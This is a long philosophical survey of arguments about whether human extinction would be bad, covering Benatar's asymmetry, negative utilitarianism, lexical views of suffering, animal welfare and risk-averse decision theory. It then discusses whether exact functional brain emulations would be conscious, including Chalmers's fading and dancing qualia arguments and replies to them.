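Being the only civilisation in the universe can't make humanity valuable if it isn't valuable already. But if moral agency is precious, it matters a great deal whether humans are the only moral agents, because other civilisations would still have moral agents after humans went extinct.

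Knutzen doubts that moral goals give us any reason to continue the species. We should build fair institutions so that any people who exist treat each other fairly, but this gives us no reason to make sure that people exist. Similarly, a doctor has good reason to cure her patients but no reason to want more people to fall ill so that she can cure them. Mogensen quotes a suggestion by Roger Crisp and Theron Pummer that we promote justice by preventing injustice. If so, the surest way to promote justice would be to have no more people, though Mogensen adds that other values could still make that outcome worse overall.

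These points are weaker when moral agents can help someone else. Wild animals will get diseases and starve whether or not humans exist, and only moral agents could decide to do something about it. But the value of moral agency then depends on what people do with it. So far, people have used it both to factory-farm animals and to protect them, and understanding what is right also makes it possible to knowingly do wrong. Jonas and Ord can reply that the capacity itself is worth having, however people use it. That makes it a final value like Frick's, and we again have to ask how much it is worth.

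### How much is the extra value worth?

Fanciullo argues that nobody can give a satisfactory answer to this question. He compares "additional value" views, such as those of Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard, with a "welfare aggregation" view, on which the value of humanity's future depends only on how many lives it contains and how good they are.

He starts with extinction through a lack of births, so that premature deaths don't affect the comparison. He then imagines a future in which everyone's life is miserable and things can never improve. He thinks we should clearly prefer extinction, and that anyone with a plausible additional value view will agree. They will probably also prefer extinction to a future in which every life is just barely not worth living. If every life is barely worth living, they will prefer survival. (People who hold the critical-level view may not, but Fanciullo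 thinks this counts against their view.)

A series of other futures lies between the last two, each differing from the next in the quality of one life. On the welfare aggregation view, survival stops being better than extinction when good and bad lives balance. At what point does it stop being better on the other views?

Fanciullo doesn't use numbers, but a small example shows the difficulty. Suppose there will be 1,000 more people, each with a welfare of 1 or −1, and extinction has a value of 0. The last two columns add a value of 100 or 300 for humanity's survival.

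| Good lives | Bad lives | Welfare alone | With an extra 100 | With an extra 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,300 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| 499 | 501 | −2 | 98 | 298 |
| 400 | 600 | −200 | −100 | 100 |
| 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 | −900 | −700 |

If a future with 499 good lives and 501 bad ones is not better than extinction, humanity's extra value can be at most 2, the difference between one person having a good life and having a bad one. Fanciullo says this is far too little for what philosophers call humanity's "final" value. If this future is better than extinction, we have to say how many more lives can become bad before extinction is preferable. With an extra value of 100, the future and extinction are equally good at 450 good lives, and with 300 they are equally good at 350. Fanciullo sees no reason to choose one answer over another.

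The two outcomes might be incommensurate, like the choices facing Sartre's student. Fanciullo considers a reply of this kind, on which survival with slightly more bad lives than good is neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. But a future in which all the lives are bad is supposed to be definitely worse than extinction, so we still need to say where in the series futures become definitely worse. We could say this happens only when no good lives are left, but Fanciullo thinks it implausible that one life barely worth living could make so much difference.

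A defender of additional value could say instead that humanity has its extra value only if the sum of welfare isn't negative. Fanciullo objects that there would be little point in believing in this extra value, because it would decide between survival and extinction only when the sum was exactly zero. But the extra value could still be enormous in every future that meets the condition, just as a university can give a large scholarship to every student who passes an exam, even those who pass by one mark. It could also affect how much people today should give up to prevent extinction. The difficulty is that one life going slightly worse could then destroy all of this value.

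Fanciullo has since narrowed his criticism. In *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), he distinguishes "outright" additional value from additional value that humanity has only under certain conditions. He argues that many conditional views can avoid the recent attacks entirely, but that they face a further challenge.

The 2024 argument is limited even against outright views. Most people can't say how much comfort they would give up to keep a friend, yet they don't conclude that friendship has no value of its own. Fanciullo accepts that humanity's extra value might have a correct weight that we have no way of knowing. He claims only that we should be suspicious of additional value views when a simpler view is available whose implications are always clear, not that he has shown them to be false.

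The simpler view may be wrong even if it is clear. Owen Clifton objects, in an abstract posted by Queen's University, that a dystopia may contain more net happiness than a utopia, so maximising happiness can't explain why it would be terrible to lose a utopian future but not a dystopian one. People who accept neutrality deny that the happiness of new people is a reason to create them, so they have already rejected the simpler view. They may find it easier to accept an extra value that they can't weigh precisely than to accept that nothing is lost when humanity ends.

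## Could extinction be better than survival?

Almost anyone would prefer extinction to a future in which every life was miserable and nothing could improve. Pro-extinctionists think the future we are likely to have is also worse than extinction. Some argue this out of pity for the people who would live in it, and others because of what humans do to animals. The South African philosopher David Benatar, the best-known defender of extinction, calls these the philanthropic and misanthropic arguments. A newer argument is that, although the future will probably be good, the risk of a terrible one is too great.

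### Benatar's asymmetry

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm. His main argument rests on four claims.

| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

The right-hand column is the controversial one. Benatar thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. He thinks this explains the appeal of the procreation asymmetry. It would also explain why we feel sorry for people suffering in a distant country, but don't grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an empty island.

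If we compare the columns, never existing is better as far as pain goes and no worse as far as pleasure goes, because the missing pleasure isn't bad. Benatar accepts that this would make even a blissful life with one pinprick worse than never existing. Since every real life contains some pain, he concludes that "it would be better, all things considered, if there were no more people". He thinks the same about all other conscious creatures.

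Benatar does not conclude that people should die. A life can be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting, because someone who already exists usually has an interest in staying alive. He therefore distinguishes between killing humanity off, which cuts people's lives short against their interests, and letting it die out, which only requires people to stop having children. He admits the last generation would suffer, but some generation has to be last, and an earlier end means fewer people come into existence to be harmed.

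Mogensen tests the argument by dividing a life into two periods and giving each a number for how well it goes.

| Life | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Never exists | absent | absent |
| Mild pleasure throughout | 1 | 1 |
| Bliss, then slight pain | 5 | −1 |

The life at (1, 1) contains no pain, so Benatar considers it no worse than never existing. The life at (5, −1) seems better for the person than (1, 1), since she gains four units in the first period and loses only two in the second. So (5, −1) can't be worse than never existing either. But it contains some pain, which by Benatar's argument is enough to make it worse. Mogensen attributes this contradiction to Benatar's reliance on the decomposition principle, that something bad plus something neutral must be bad.

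Benatar could deny that (5, −1) is better than (1, 1). But that would seem to commit him to saying that it is never better for us to go through pain at one time for the sake of greater happiness at another, as marathon runners do. He might do better to say that the comparison depends on the alternatives. Someone who exists would miss the extra bliss, so it counts when we compare two lives she might lead, but not when we compare a life with never existing. He would then hold that (5, −1) is better than (1, 1), that (1, 1) is no worse than never existing, and that (5, −1) is worse than never existing. Many people would find it easier to give up his asymmetry than to accept these three claims together.

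Benatar also has an argument that doesn't depend on the asymmetry. He thinks that human lives are full of discomfort and frustrated desires, and that psychological biases make us rate them much too highly. In an international survey that Mogensen cites, about 84 per cent of people said they were very or quite happy. They may well have exaggerated, but someone whose life isn't worth living would have to exaggerate a great deal to call themselves happy. And if we distrust what people say about their own lives, it's not clear whose judgment we should trust instead.

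### The painless world-exploder

*Negative utilitarianism* is the view that we should minimise suffering, and that happiness doesn't count. Karl Popper seemed to endorse it when he wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", though he later rejected that reading of his words. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a weapon that could kill every human instantly and painlessly. Everyone will suffer at least a little if they go on living, so a negative utilitarian should want someone to use the weapon. Smart called the person who did so "the saviour of mankind".

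Mogensen points out that animals would go on suffering without us, so killing only humans might not minimise suffering. The weapon in Smart's case must therefore kill animals too. Many philosophers treat the corrected case as a decisive objection. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, tries to avoid it by revising the theory so that value depends on needs rather than on pleasure and pain.

Knutsson (2019) thinks, in *The world destruction argument*, that it is a mistake to reject negative utilitarianism for this reason and then adopt traditional utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally. Suppose the world has become a paradise with no suffering, and its future welfare will total 1,000. Someone can painlessly kill everybody and replace them with new beings whose welfare will total 1,001. Traditional utilitarianism implies that this would be right. Negative utilitarianism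 doesn't recommend it, because there is no suffering to remove, but it would recommend destroying a paradise in which people still got occasional mild headaches.

Traditional utilitarians can say that such opportunities never arise in real life, or that people who tried to calculate whether to kill everyone would probably get it wrong. Knutsson replies that negative utilitarians can use the same defences. He seems right that neither side can accuse the other of holding a uniquely murderous theory. On both theories, only the resulting welfare determines whether an act is right, so people have no right not to be killed that could forbid killing them for a better result.

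But the two theories still disagree about whether an empty world would be better. Suppose paradise ends peacefully, without anyone being killed. A negative utilitarian would see this as an improvement because it ends even minor suffering, such as headaches, while a traditional utilitarian would think something wonderful had been lost. Knutsson sets aside the general objection that negative utilitarianism gives suffering too much weight, but that objection is the more important one for the question of extinction.

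### Could some suffering be beyond compensation?

Someone can value happiness and still doubt that it can make up for the worst suffering. In *Would Extinction be so Bad?*, Crisp asks us to suppose that you could deflect an asteroid that is about to destroy all life on Earth. To judge whether you should, he borrows the philosopher C. I. Lewis's test, in which you imagine living through all the experiences an outcome contains. If God offered Crisp the chance to live through every pain and pleasure still to come, he would turn it down.

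Crisp then imagines a choice between ceasing to exist now and having an hour of torture by electric shock, followed by as much pleasure as you like. He thinks it would not be unreasonable to hold that no amount of pleasure could make up for that hour. If so, the best outcome would be for the asteroid to hit, since any long future will contain many such hours. We may underrate this argument because agony is hard to remember. Crisp quotes the writer Harriet Martineau, who suffered terribly from a tumour and said during a remission that her memory could get no hold on the pain. He claims only that extinction might be good and that we should think about it more.

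Lewis's test may bias the answer because it puts everyone's torture into one life, when nobody will actually experience all of it. The view that no pleasure could compensate for an hour of agony also has a problem with risk. Every car journey carries a tiny chance of an agonising accident, so defenders of the view must explain why it is ever reasonable to drive to a friend's house for dinner. Michael Huemer has argued that views of this kind lead to absurd results when applied to risky choices, though some philosophers have tried to adapt them.

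Philosophers call such views *lexical*, after the way dictionaries order words, where later letters matter only if the earlier ones are the same. Critics sometimes imagine a hot object that becomes infinitely worse to touch when its temperature rises by one degree. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, replies that a lexical view can be about how bad an experience feels rather than what causes it, and that it doesn't need an abrupt break.

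Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that many people may already be committed to a lexical view. Let a *tortured* life be one with extremely negative lifetime welfare, and a *lousy* life be one that is almost but not quite worth living. His two main premises are these:

- Some number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, would be worse than any number of lousy ones.
- However many good lives we add to the world, adding enough lousy lives along with them makes the whole addition bad.

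He also assumes that we can always say whether one population is better than, worse than, or equally as good as another, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that adding the same people to two populations never changes which is better.

The first half of the proof shows that even one tortured life is worse than any number of lousy ones. Suppose instead that one tortured life were at least as good as some number *k* of lousy lives. Then two tortured lives would be at least as good as 2*k* lousy ones, because we could replace each tortured life in turn with *k* lousy ones without making things better. In the same way, ten billion tortured lives would be at least as good as ten billion times *k* lousy ones, which contradicts the first premise.

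For the second half, let *X* be the existing population, *Y* any group of good lives, *L* a lousy life and *T* a tortured one, and read ≻ as "is better than". By the second premise, there is some number *n* of lousy lives for which

$$X \succ X + Y + nL$$

One tortured life is worse than *n* lousy ones, so

$$X + Y + nL \succ X + Y + T$$

So *X* is better than *X* + *Y* + *T*. A single tortured life makes the addition bad, even if *Y* contains trillions of wonderful lives.

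On this view, extinction seems better than survival if anyone in the future will live a tortured life. Mogensen doesn't say we should accept this conclusion. He notes that someone could define a tortured life as one so bad that perhaps nobody will ever live it. That would make the view less alarming, but also less faithful to the thought behind it, which is usually about horrors people have already suffered.

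Denying that we can always compare two populations doesn't help much, because the remaining assumptions still imply that some number of tortured lives, perhaps more than one, can't be compensated for. So we probably have to reject a main premise. We could say that enough lousy lives would be worse than ten billion people in lifelong agony, which many people find repugnant. Or we could say that some lives are so good that they would be worth adding no matter how many lousy lives came with them.

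People sometimes support lexical views with Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in filth and misery. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who walk away. Mogensen thinks they are reacting to the wrong done to the child rather than judging that the city's happiness can't compensate for her suffering. He changes the story so that the child lives in a far-off country, the city doesn't depend on her misery, and rescuing her would destroy the city. He then no longer feels that the city should be sacrificed. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* objects that the child's condition, though horrific, is very mild compared with the worst suffering there is. The objection is fair because a lexical view needn't claim that every kind of misery is beyond compensation.

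### What humans do to other animals

In Gulf News' *Would human extinction be a tragedy?*, the philosopher Todd May argues that our extinction would be a tragedy but might still make the world better. He thinks something valuable would be lost, but that we cause animals unimaginable suffering and will probably continue to. He doesn't ask living people to die, because they have a lot to lose, while people who are never born give up nothing.

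Farming provides the clearest examples of harm, but experts disagree even there. Knutsson reports scores from the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood and the animal welfare specialist Sara Shields, who estimated the lifetime welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10.

| Animal | Norwood | Shields |
|---|---|---|
| Meat chickens | 3 | −8 |
| Caged laying hens | −8 | −7 |
| Pigs | −2 | −5 |
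| Dairy cows | 4 | 0 |
| Beef cattle | 6 | 2 |

The two sets of scores nearly agree about caged hens but differ by eleven points on chickens raised for meat. These chickens matter most to the total because there are so many of them, with nearly nine billion produced on American farms in 2007. Norwood and his colleague Jayson Lusk describe the birds' lives as short and dull, but with plenty of food and water, and say only about 5 per cent die before slaughter. Others emphasise that the birds never see the sun and spend most of the day lying in dirty litter, where many develop blisters and sores. Knutsson thinks Norwood's scores are too optimistic. Both sets of scores are personal judgments, so they can't settle whether these lives are worth living.

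The effect on wild animals is even less clear. Research from 2014 and 2015, which Mogensen cites, found that land vertebrates had declined in number by an average of 28 per cent over forty years, and marine vertebrates by 22 per cent. This counts against humanity only if the missing animals would have had lives worth living. Many species produce enormous numbers of young, almost all of which soon die, and some philosophers conclude that most wild animals have bad lives. If they are right, humans have reduced suffering in the wild, and our extinction might let it increase again.

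If wild animals' lives are barely worth living, choosing between us and them resembles the repugnant conclusion, with humans as the smaller population. Someone with the critical-level view might even think that most animals make the world worse, because their welfare is above zero but below the critical level. Mogensen finds it astonishing that emptying the planet of animals would then hardly count against us. Some defenders of the view set a lower critical level for animals that have little sense of their own past and future. But if the level for ants is zero, enough ants with lives barely worth living would be better than any number of flourishing humans.

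May could rest his argument on farm animals alone. Mogensen considers the reply that some human lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives could outweigh them. The version of the total view that gives each life two numbers, for higher and lower goods, has this result because it compares the higher goods first. If we add one human life at (100, 0) to a billion chickens, each at (0, −1), the total is (100, −1 billion), which ranks above an empty world at (0, 0).

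But the total would also rank above an empty world if each chicken were at (0, −1,000), so the reply is believable only if it is limited to lives just below zero. Mogensen suggests that the average American meat chicken might have such a life, which is reasonable if Norwood is roughly right but hard to believe if Shields is. Even if the reply succeeds, it shows only that humanity with factory farms is better than no humanity, and humanity without factory farms would be better still.

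### Is survival too great a risk?

*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) begins with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. She can visit a nature reserve where she is sure to see 49, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve offers more on average, but Pettigrew thinks it is rational for her to choose the first.

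The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that allows this. Suppose an option has a worse outcome with value *w* and a better one with value *b*, and the probability of the better one is *p*. Its risk-weighted value is

$$w + r(p)\,(b-w)$$

The function *r* turns the probability into a weight. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected value. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the chance of doing better gets less weight than its probability, so the bad outcome gets more.

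Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, give an example of how this could favour extinction. Suppose humanity has a 70 per cent chance of reaching a utopia worth 100 and a 30 per cent chance of ending up in a dystopia worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. Survival is better in expectation, because its expected value is 70 − 30 = 40. But with *r*(*p*) = *p*², the 0.7 becomes 0.49, and survival is worth −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, which is slightly worse than extinction.

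Pettigrew's own model has four possible futures. He measures their value in years of extremely happy human life.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one, so expected value strongly favours survival. But a person who is only moderately cautious, with the risk function *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, gives the miserable future nearly five times as much weight as the happy one. On these assumptions, that person should give to Pettigrew's imagined Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity, rather than to his Happy Future Fund, which tries to prevent extinction.

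Pettigrew thinks the argument may apply even to people who enjoy taking risks. Suppose the leader of eight roped hikers can't consult the others and must decide whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Three of the hikers would rather turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back, because when we might harm other people we should give extra weight to the preferences of the more cautious. Buchak goes further and holds, as Mogensen (2024) explains, that we should avoid risk by default when our choices mainly affect future people.

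Kowalczyk and Venkatesh explain the hikers case more simply, by saying that we shouldn't expose people to serious danger without their consent. They also argue that we can't defer to future people's attitudes when our choices affect who those people will be. Suppose you could have a child now, who would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. Or you could wait and have a different child, who would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up loving risk. The cautious child's attitude favours the certain life and the bold child's favours the gamble, so whichever child you had, her attitude would imply that you should have had the other.

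Some people are cautious themselves, so they don't need to adopt anyone else's attitude to risk. Mogensen replies that extinction isn't safe either. Animals would still live and suffer. If an artificial intelligence with alien goals had wiped us out, it might do things we can't predict. We also don't know how much happiness or misery there is elsewhere in the universe, and on Buchak's theory this can change which option is better.

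We can see this by adding the rest of the universe to the earlier gamble. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that its total welfare is −1,000, a 60 per cent chance that it is 0, and a 20 per cent chance that it is 1,000. Choosing extinction no longer guarantees a total of 0, so it is a gamble too. Under the same cautious rule, applied to all the possible totals, extinction is worth −320 and survival about −298. Survival is better again, although humanity's own prospects haven't changed. Mogensen gets a similar result for Pettigrew's four futures, using deliberately crude guesses about the rest of the universe. Survival is better there even with *r*(*p*) = *p*^21.

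The cautious rule itself implies that distant aliens could affect whether our extinction would be good. If that seems absurd, it is a reason to doubt the rule rather than Mogensen's reply. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe another strange result. Suppose a second planet faces the same gamble as ours and will turn out the same way. We can go extinct now, or wait for an even chance of being able to stop civilisation from arising there, and then go extinct. Under the rule, going extinct now has a value of −2 and waiting has a value of −15.5, so we should not wait, even though waiting might prevent a gamble that is bad under the same rule. Someone who only wanted to prevent great suffering would have a reason to wait.

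Pettigrew says he doesn't know what to conclude. He hopes that readers will think harder about risk, not that they will change which charities they support.

### Better, but not by killing

Nearly all these philosophers reject killing people to bring about extinction, and they can do so consistently. Benatar and May think death is usually a serious loss for those who are already alive. Mogensen's arguments only rank outcomes, which leaves open what we may do to reach the best one. Methods that don't involve killing also face objections. For example, a virus that secretly sterilised everyone would deprive billions of people of the choice of whether to have children.

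Strict utilitarians can't appeal to rights in this way, so they need a practical reason, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh offer one. Humanity is very unlikely to die out voluntarily, because even a small group that kept having children might continue the species. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, admits that voluntary extinction would require everyone to take part and nobody to get pregnant by accident. Anyone determined to end humanity would therefore probably turn to war, engineered diseases or something equally violent. If the attempt failed, the survivors could be left with the long, miserable future it was meant to prevent.

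The same effort would be better used to oppose tyranny, war and factory farming, which would make a miserable future less likely and also help people and animals alive today. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh say only that nobody is in a position to choose an early, peaceful extinction. They don't claim that this settles whether it would be better than a later one.

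## Would an exact functional copy of a brain be conscious?

Many of the lives that could make a long future wonderful or terrible would exist only in software. If emulations had no experiences, nobody would enjoy those lives or suffer in them, even if the emulations talked convincingly about their feelings.

Philosophers who expect emulations to be conscious usually rely on *functionalism*, the view that something is a pain or a belief because of its causal role (what causes it and what it causes), regardless of the material that fills the role. For example, injuries usually cause pain, and pain makes us wince and want it to stop. On this view, any state that plays the whole role is pain. Similarly, one clock keeps time with brass gears and another with a quartz crystal, but both are clocks because of what they do.

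### Can different materials support the same mind?

The traditional argument for functionalism starts from *multiple realisation*, the idea that physically different systems can have the same mental state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, philosophers used this idea in their most influential argument against an older view that each kind of mental state is just a kind of brain state. If pain were just a certain kind of activity in human brain cells, an octopus couldn't feel it, because its nervous system is so unlike ours. But most people think an injured octopus might well be in pain. If it is, we seem to share with it the role that pain plays.

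In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that physically different creatures would share mental states. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, thinks this now looks much less likely, because a thing's function limits what it can be made of, and neuroscientists have found that brains depend on much more than all-or-nothing electrical signals. Even if octopuses share some of our mental states, they are also made of living cells, so this would be little evidence about computers.

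Schwitzgebel (2026), in *New Paper in Draft*, presents a different argument, developed with Jeremy Pober. Many behaviourally sophisticated species have probably evolved across the universe, and some are probably made of very different materials from us. It would be a strange coincidence if only creatures with our biology were conscious. This is a reason to think that consciousness can occur in more than one material, but it doesn't settle which ones, and Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about whether computer chips are among them.

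Applied to emulation, the functionalist's argument goes like this:

1. If a brain is conscious, anything with the same causal organisation at a fine enough level is conscious too.
2. A good emulation of a conscious brain has the same causal organisation at that level.
3. So a good emulation of a conscious brain is conscious.

Several scientific theories of consciousness fit the first premise, and Mandelbaum (2022) discusses two of them in *Everything and More*. On the higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when we have a thought about it. On the global workspace theory, a state is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as reasoning and speech. Both theories describe roles that software could presumably fill. Mandelbaum contrasts them with the biological theory, on which consciousness needs the particular machinery of our brains.

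### Which level has to be copied?

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) describes a system's causal organisation by dividing the system into parts, listing the states each part can be in, and specifying how each part's next state depends on the present states of all the parts and on outside input. Two systems have the same organisation if the same description fits both, even if the parts are cells in one and chips in the other. This is close to what Sandberg and Bostrom require of an emulation.

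But many such descriptions fit a single brain. At a coarse level, a brain has two parts, the left and right hemispheres. At finer levels, the parts might be networks, single neurons, or the molecules inside them. Chalmers chooses a level fine enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation, and thinks the level of single neurons is probably fine enough.

Mandelbaum considers a cruder copy, based on a *connectome*, a map of the connections between all of a brain's neurons. He argues that a connectome leaves out too much. Chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine alter how neurons respond, and can turn a whole circuit on or off. They affect every neuron and synapse in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. Scientists mapped the worm's connectome in 1986 but still have little idea what most of the connections do. In humans, drugs can quickly bring on sleep,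 excitement or hallucinations, probably without changing any connections.

A copy that left out these chemicals might be listless even if the original person was full of energy. Mandelbaum concludes that we must either accept the biological theory or become "subneural functionalists", who think the important roles belong to things smaller than neurons. Subneural functionalists can keep the first premise, but the second becomes much harder to defend, because technicians might have to copy a brain molecule by molecule and might never manage it.

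The economist Robin Hanson, in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, replies that people who discuss emulation have known this for decades, and that most of them never expected the pattern of connections to be enough. Most participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought an emulation would need more detail than the firing of neurons, which supports him. Mandelbaum's evidence is therefore a good objection to copying only the connectome but a weaker one to emulation, because a listless copy of an energetic woman doesn't behave as her brain would and so isn't an emulation of her.

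*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that evidence about brain chemistry can support two different conclusions. One is that a program must represent the chemistry to be conscious, which only limits what kind of program could be conscious. The other is that the chemistry must be physically present. In that case no program could be conscious, however detailed, because even one that tracked every molecule of serotonin would contain no serotonin.

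### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers argues that functional role is enough for consciousness by assuming the opposite and trying to derive something unbelievable. He supposes that Robot, a silicon copy of his own brain, isn't conscious. Robot has a chip in place of each neuron, and the chips affect one another just as the neurons do.

Now imagine him at a basketball game, surrounded by shouting fans, with bright red and yellow uniforms in front of him and a throbbing headache. A surgeon replaces one of his neurons with a chip. Converters turn the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital ones and turn its output back, so the neighbouring neurons receive exactly what they would have received before. When the surgeon replaces the neuron next to it, the two chips can communicate digitally. The surgeon continues until nothing biological is left in the brain, replacing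 other kinds of brain cell too if they turn out to matter. The causal organisation never changes, so at every stage the patient cheers and complains about his head just as he would have without the surgery.

If experience is vivid at the start and absent at the end, it must either vanish at a single swap or fade gradually.

If the experience vanishes suddenly, one neuron makes the difference between a rich visual scene and nothing. The surgeon could turn the scene on and off by swapping that neuron and its replacement. Chalmers finds this hard to believe because the position of the crucial neuron would be arbitrary, and because no fundamental law we know of has sudden jumps like this. The surgeon could even work in smaller steps, so that replacing a few molecules would end the experience.

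If experience fades, someone partway through the process still has dim experience. Chalmers calls him Joe. Joe sees pale pink where the uniforms are bright red, hears the crowd as a distant rumble, and feels only a slight twinge in his head. But he has the same causal organisation as the original fan, so he still raves about the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. He sincerely judges that his experiences are vivid. He is rational, awake and paying attention, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he feels and has no way of finding out.

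When we fall asleep, our responses to the world fade along with our experiences, but Joe's responses don't fade. Chalmers thinks it much more plausible that Joe's experience never faded either, in which case Robot is conscious. He calls this the *fading qualia* argument, after the philosophers' term for the felt qualities of experience.

The philosopher John Searle suggested that the patient might realise he was going blind and want to cry out, but hear his own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could be producing this horrified thought. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would do if he were enjoying the game, and Searle can hardly attribute the thought to the chips.

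*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) describes a simpler version of the argument that people sometimes give, in which replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference, so consciousness survives each replacement and therefore survives them all. The same reasoning would prove that one grain of sand is a heap, since taking a single grain from a heap always leaves a heap. Chalmers avoids this mistake by allowing that consciousness might fade by degrees and objecting only to what this would imply about people like Joe.

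If the argument works for silicon, it also works for stranger materials. The surgeon could replace each neuron with a tiny person who sends the right signals to the others. Chalmers accepts that a population of people or a system of water pipes could be conscious if it were organised in the right way. Some people will take this as evidence against the argument. Chalmers answers that it is just as surprising that a mass of neurons is conscious.

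### Flipping the switch

Even if Robot is conscious, its experiences might differ from ours. Perhaps it sees blue where we see red, and the people in between see shades of purple. None of them would be badly mistaken, because they would still experience differences wherever they claimed to. Chalmers therefore gives a second argument, about *dancing qualia*.

Suppose the surgeon replaces the brain in ten equal stages. Red and blue are so different that at least one stage must change the experience enough for a person to notice, if he could compare his experience before and after it. The surgeon builds the silicon circuit for that stage and installs it beside the patient's own circuit as a backup, with a switch that determines which of them affects the rest of his brain.

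The patient looks at an apple and sees red. When the surgeon flips the switch, the silicon circuit takes over, and by assumption he now sees blue. She can flip it back and forth, so that what he sees alternates between red and blue. But both circuits affect the rest of his brain in exactly the same way, so he doesn't jump, hesitate or think that anything has changed.

Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that someone could miss such a big change in their experience while paying attention to it. He adds that if we could miss it, such changes might be happening to us all the time, because the molecules in our brains constantly change while our neurons keep doing the same jobs.

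The argument doesn't rule out very small differences between a person and his silicon copy, since he might fail to notice them. The backup circuit also can't be too large, because replacing half the brain at once might create a new person, who wouldn't be expected to notice a change.

Chalmers says there would be no point in running the experiment because we already know he would report seeing red throughout. He thinks this report would be evidence for his view, though not proof. But he would give the same report whether or not his experience had changed, so it is hard to see why it should persuade anyone who doubts his view.

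### Could someone be so wrong about their own experience?

Both arguments depend on the claim that rational, attentive people can't be badly mistaken about what they are experiencing. Some people who have gone blind insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's is as good as anyone's. As Mogensen (2025) explains in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the philosopher Ned Block disagrees. Block thinks something is wrong with Joe, because the processes Joe uses to examine his experience give him false beliefs about it. We can call Joe healthy only by assuming that health depends on causal organisation alone, which begs the question against anyone who thinks the material matters.

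In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel (2024) argues that the argument is aimed at people who doubt that Robot is conscious even though Robot insists that it is. Since they already distrust Robot's reports, they should also distrust reports from someone whose brain is nearly all silicon, but they should trust someone with a single chip. They have to stop trusting somewhere in between, and the story doesn't show whether they should stop before or after Joe.

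Schwitzgebel also explains how Joe's mistake could arise. Suppose we introspect on what we see when one part of the brain queries the visual areas. If silicon visual areas produced no experience of red but sent back the usual signal, we would wrongly judge that we were seeing red. Likewise, someone looking at a red tree through a device that turned its light green would naturally think the tree was green. Schwitzgebel admits that real introspection is unlikely to be this simple.

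A defender of the fading argument can point out that if Robot isn't conscious, nobody is there to be mistaken. We can therefore doubt Robot's reports and still think that conscious beings are reliable about their own experiences. But all our evidence for that reliability comes from creatures with living brains, so we can't tell from it whether conscious beings would still be reliable if their brains were half silicon.

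Some evidence suggests that even ordinary people can't report everything they experience. Mandelbaum describes an experiment by the psychologist George Sperling in which people briefly saw three rows of four letters. If they were cued to a row after the letters disappeared, they could name three or four of its letters, whichever row it was. Without a cue, they could name only three or four of the twelve. Block concludes that they consciously saw all twelve letters but could report only a few. Other researchers dispute this. Even if Block is right, failing to name a letter is a much smaller error than mistaking a slight twinge for a throbbing headache.

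Schwitzgebel grants that it would be neater if everyone in the series were conscious and right to think so, and he doesn't reject the conclusion that Robot is conscious. But the argument gives people who suspect the truth is less neat little reason to change their minds.

### Could consciousness become vague?

Mogensen offers a way to trust Joe's introspection and still deny that Robot is conscious. Suppose that each experience is a particular pattern of activity across the brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity, because there is no exact number of chips at which something stops being a brain.

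Mogensen compares this with a bronze statue of Aristotle that admirers replace with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point there is no definite answer to whether a bronze of Aristotle still stands there, but it definitely hasn't become a bronze of somebody else. Similarly, there may be no definite answer to whether Joe has the fan's vivid experience of the game, but he definitely doesn't have a duller one instead. A faint pink experience would still definitely be an experience. On Mogensen's account, nobody has that faint experience, so no one who is definitely conscious is badly mistaken, and there is no particular swap at which consciousness definitely ends.

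Many philosophers, including Chalmers, think that consciousness can't be borderline in this way. They would say that either there is something it is like to be Joe or there isn't. Mogensen replies that a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious life is hard to believe, because conscious animals evolved very gradually from single cells. He also thinks it is unfair to assume a sharp boundary when arguing against people who identify consciousness with brain activity, since what counts as brain activity is obviously vague.

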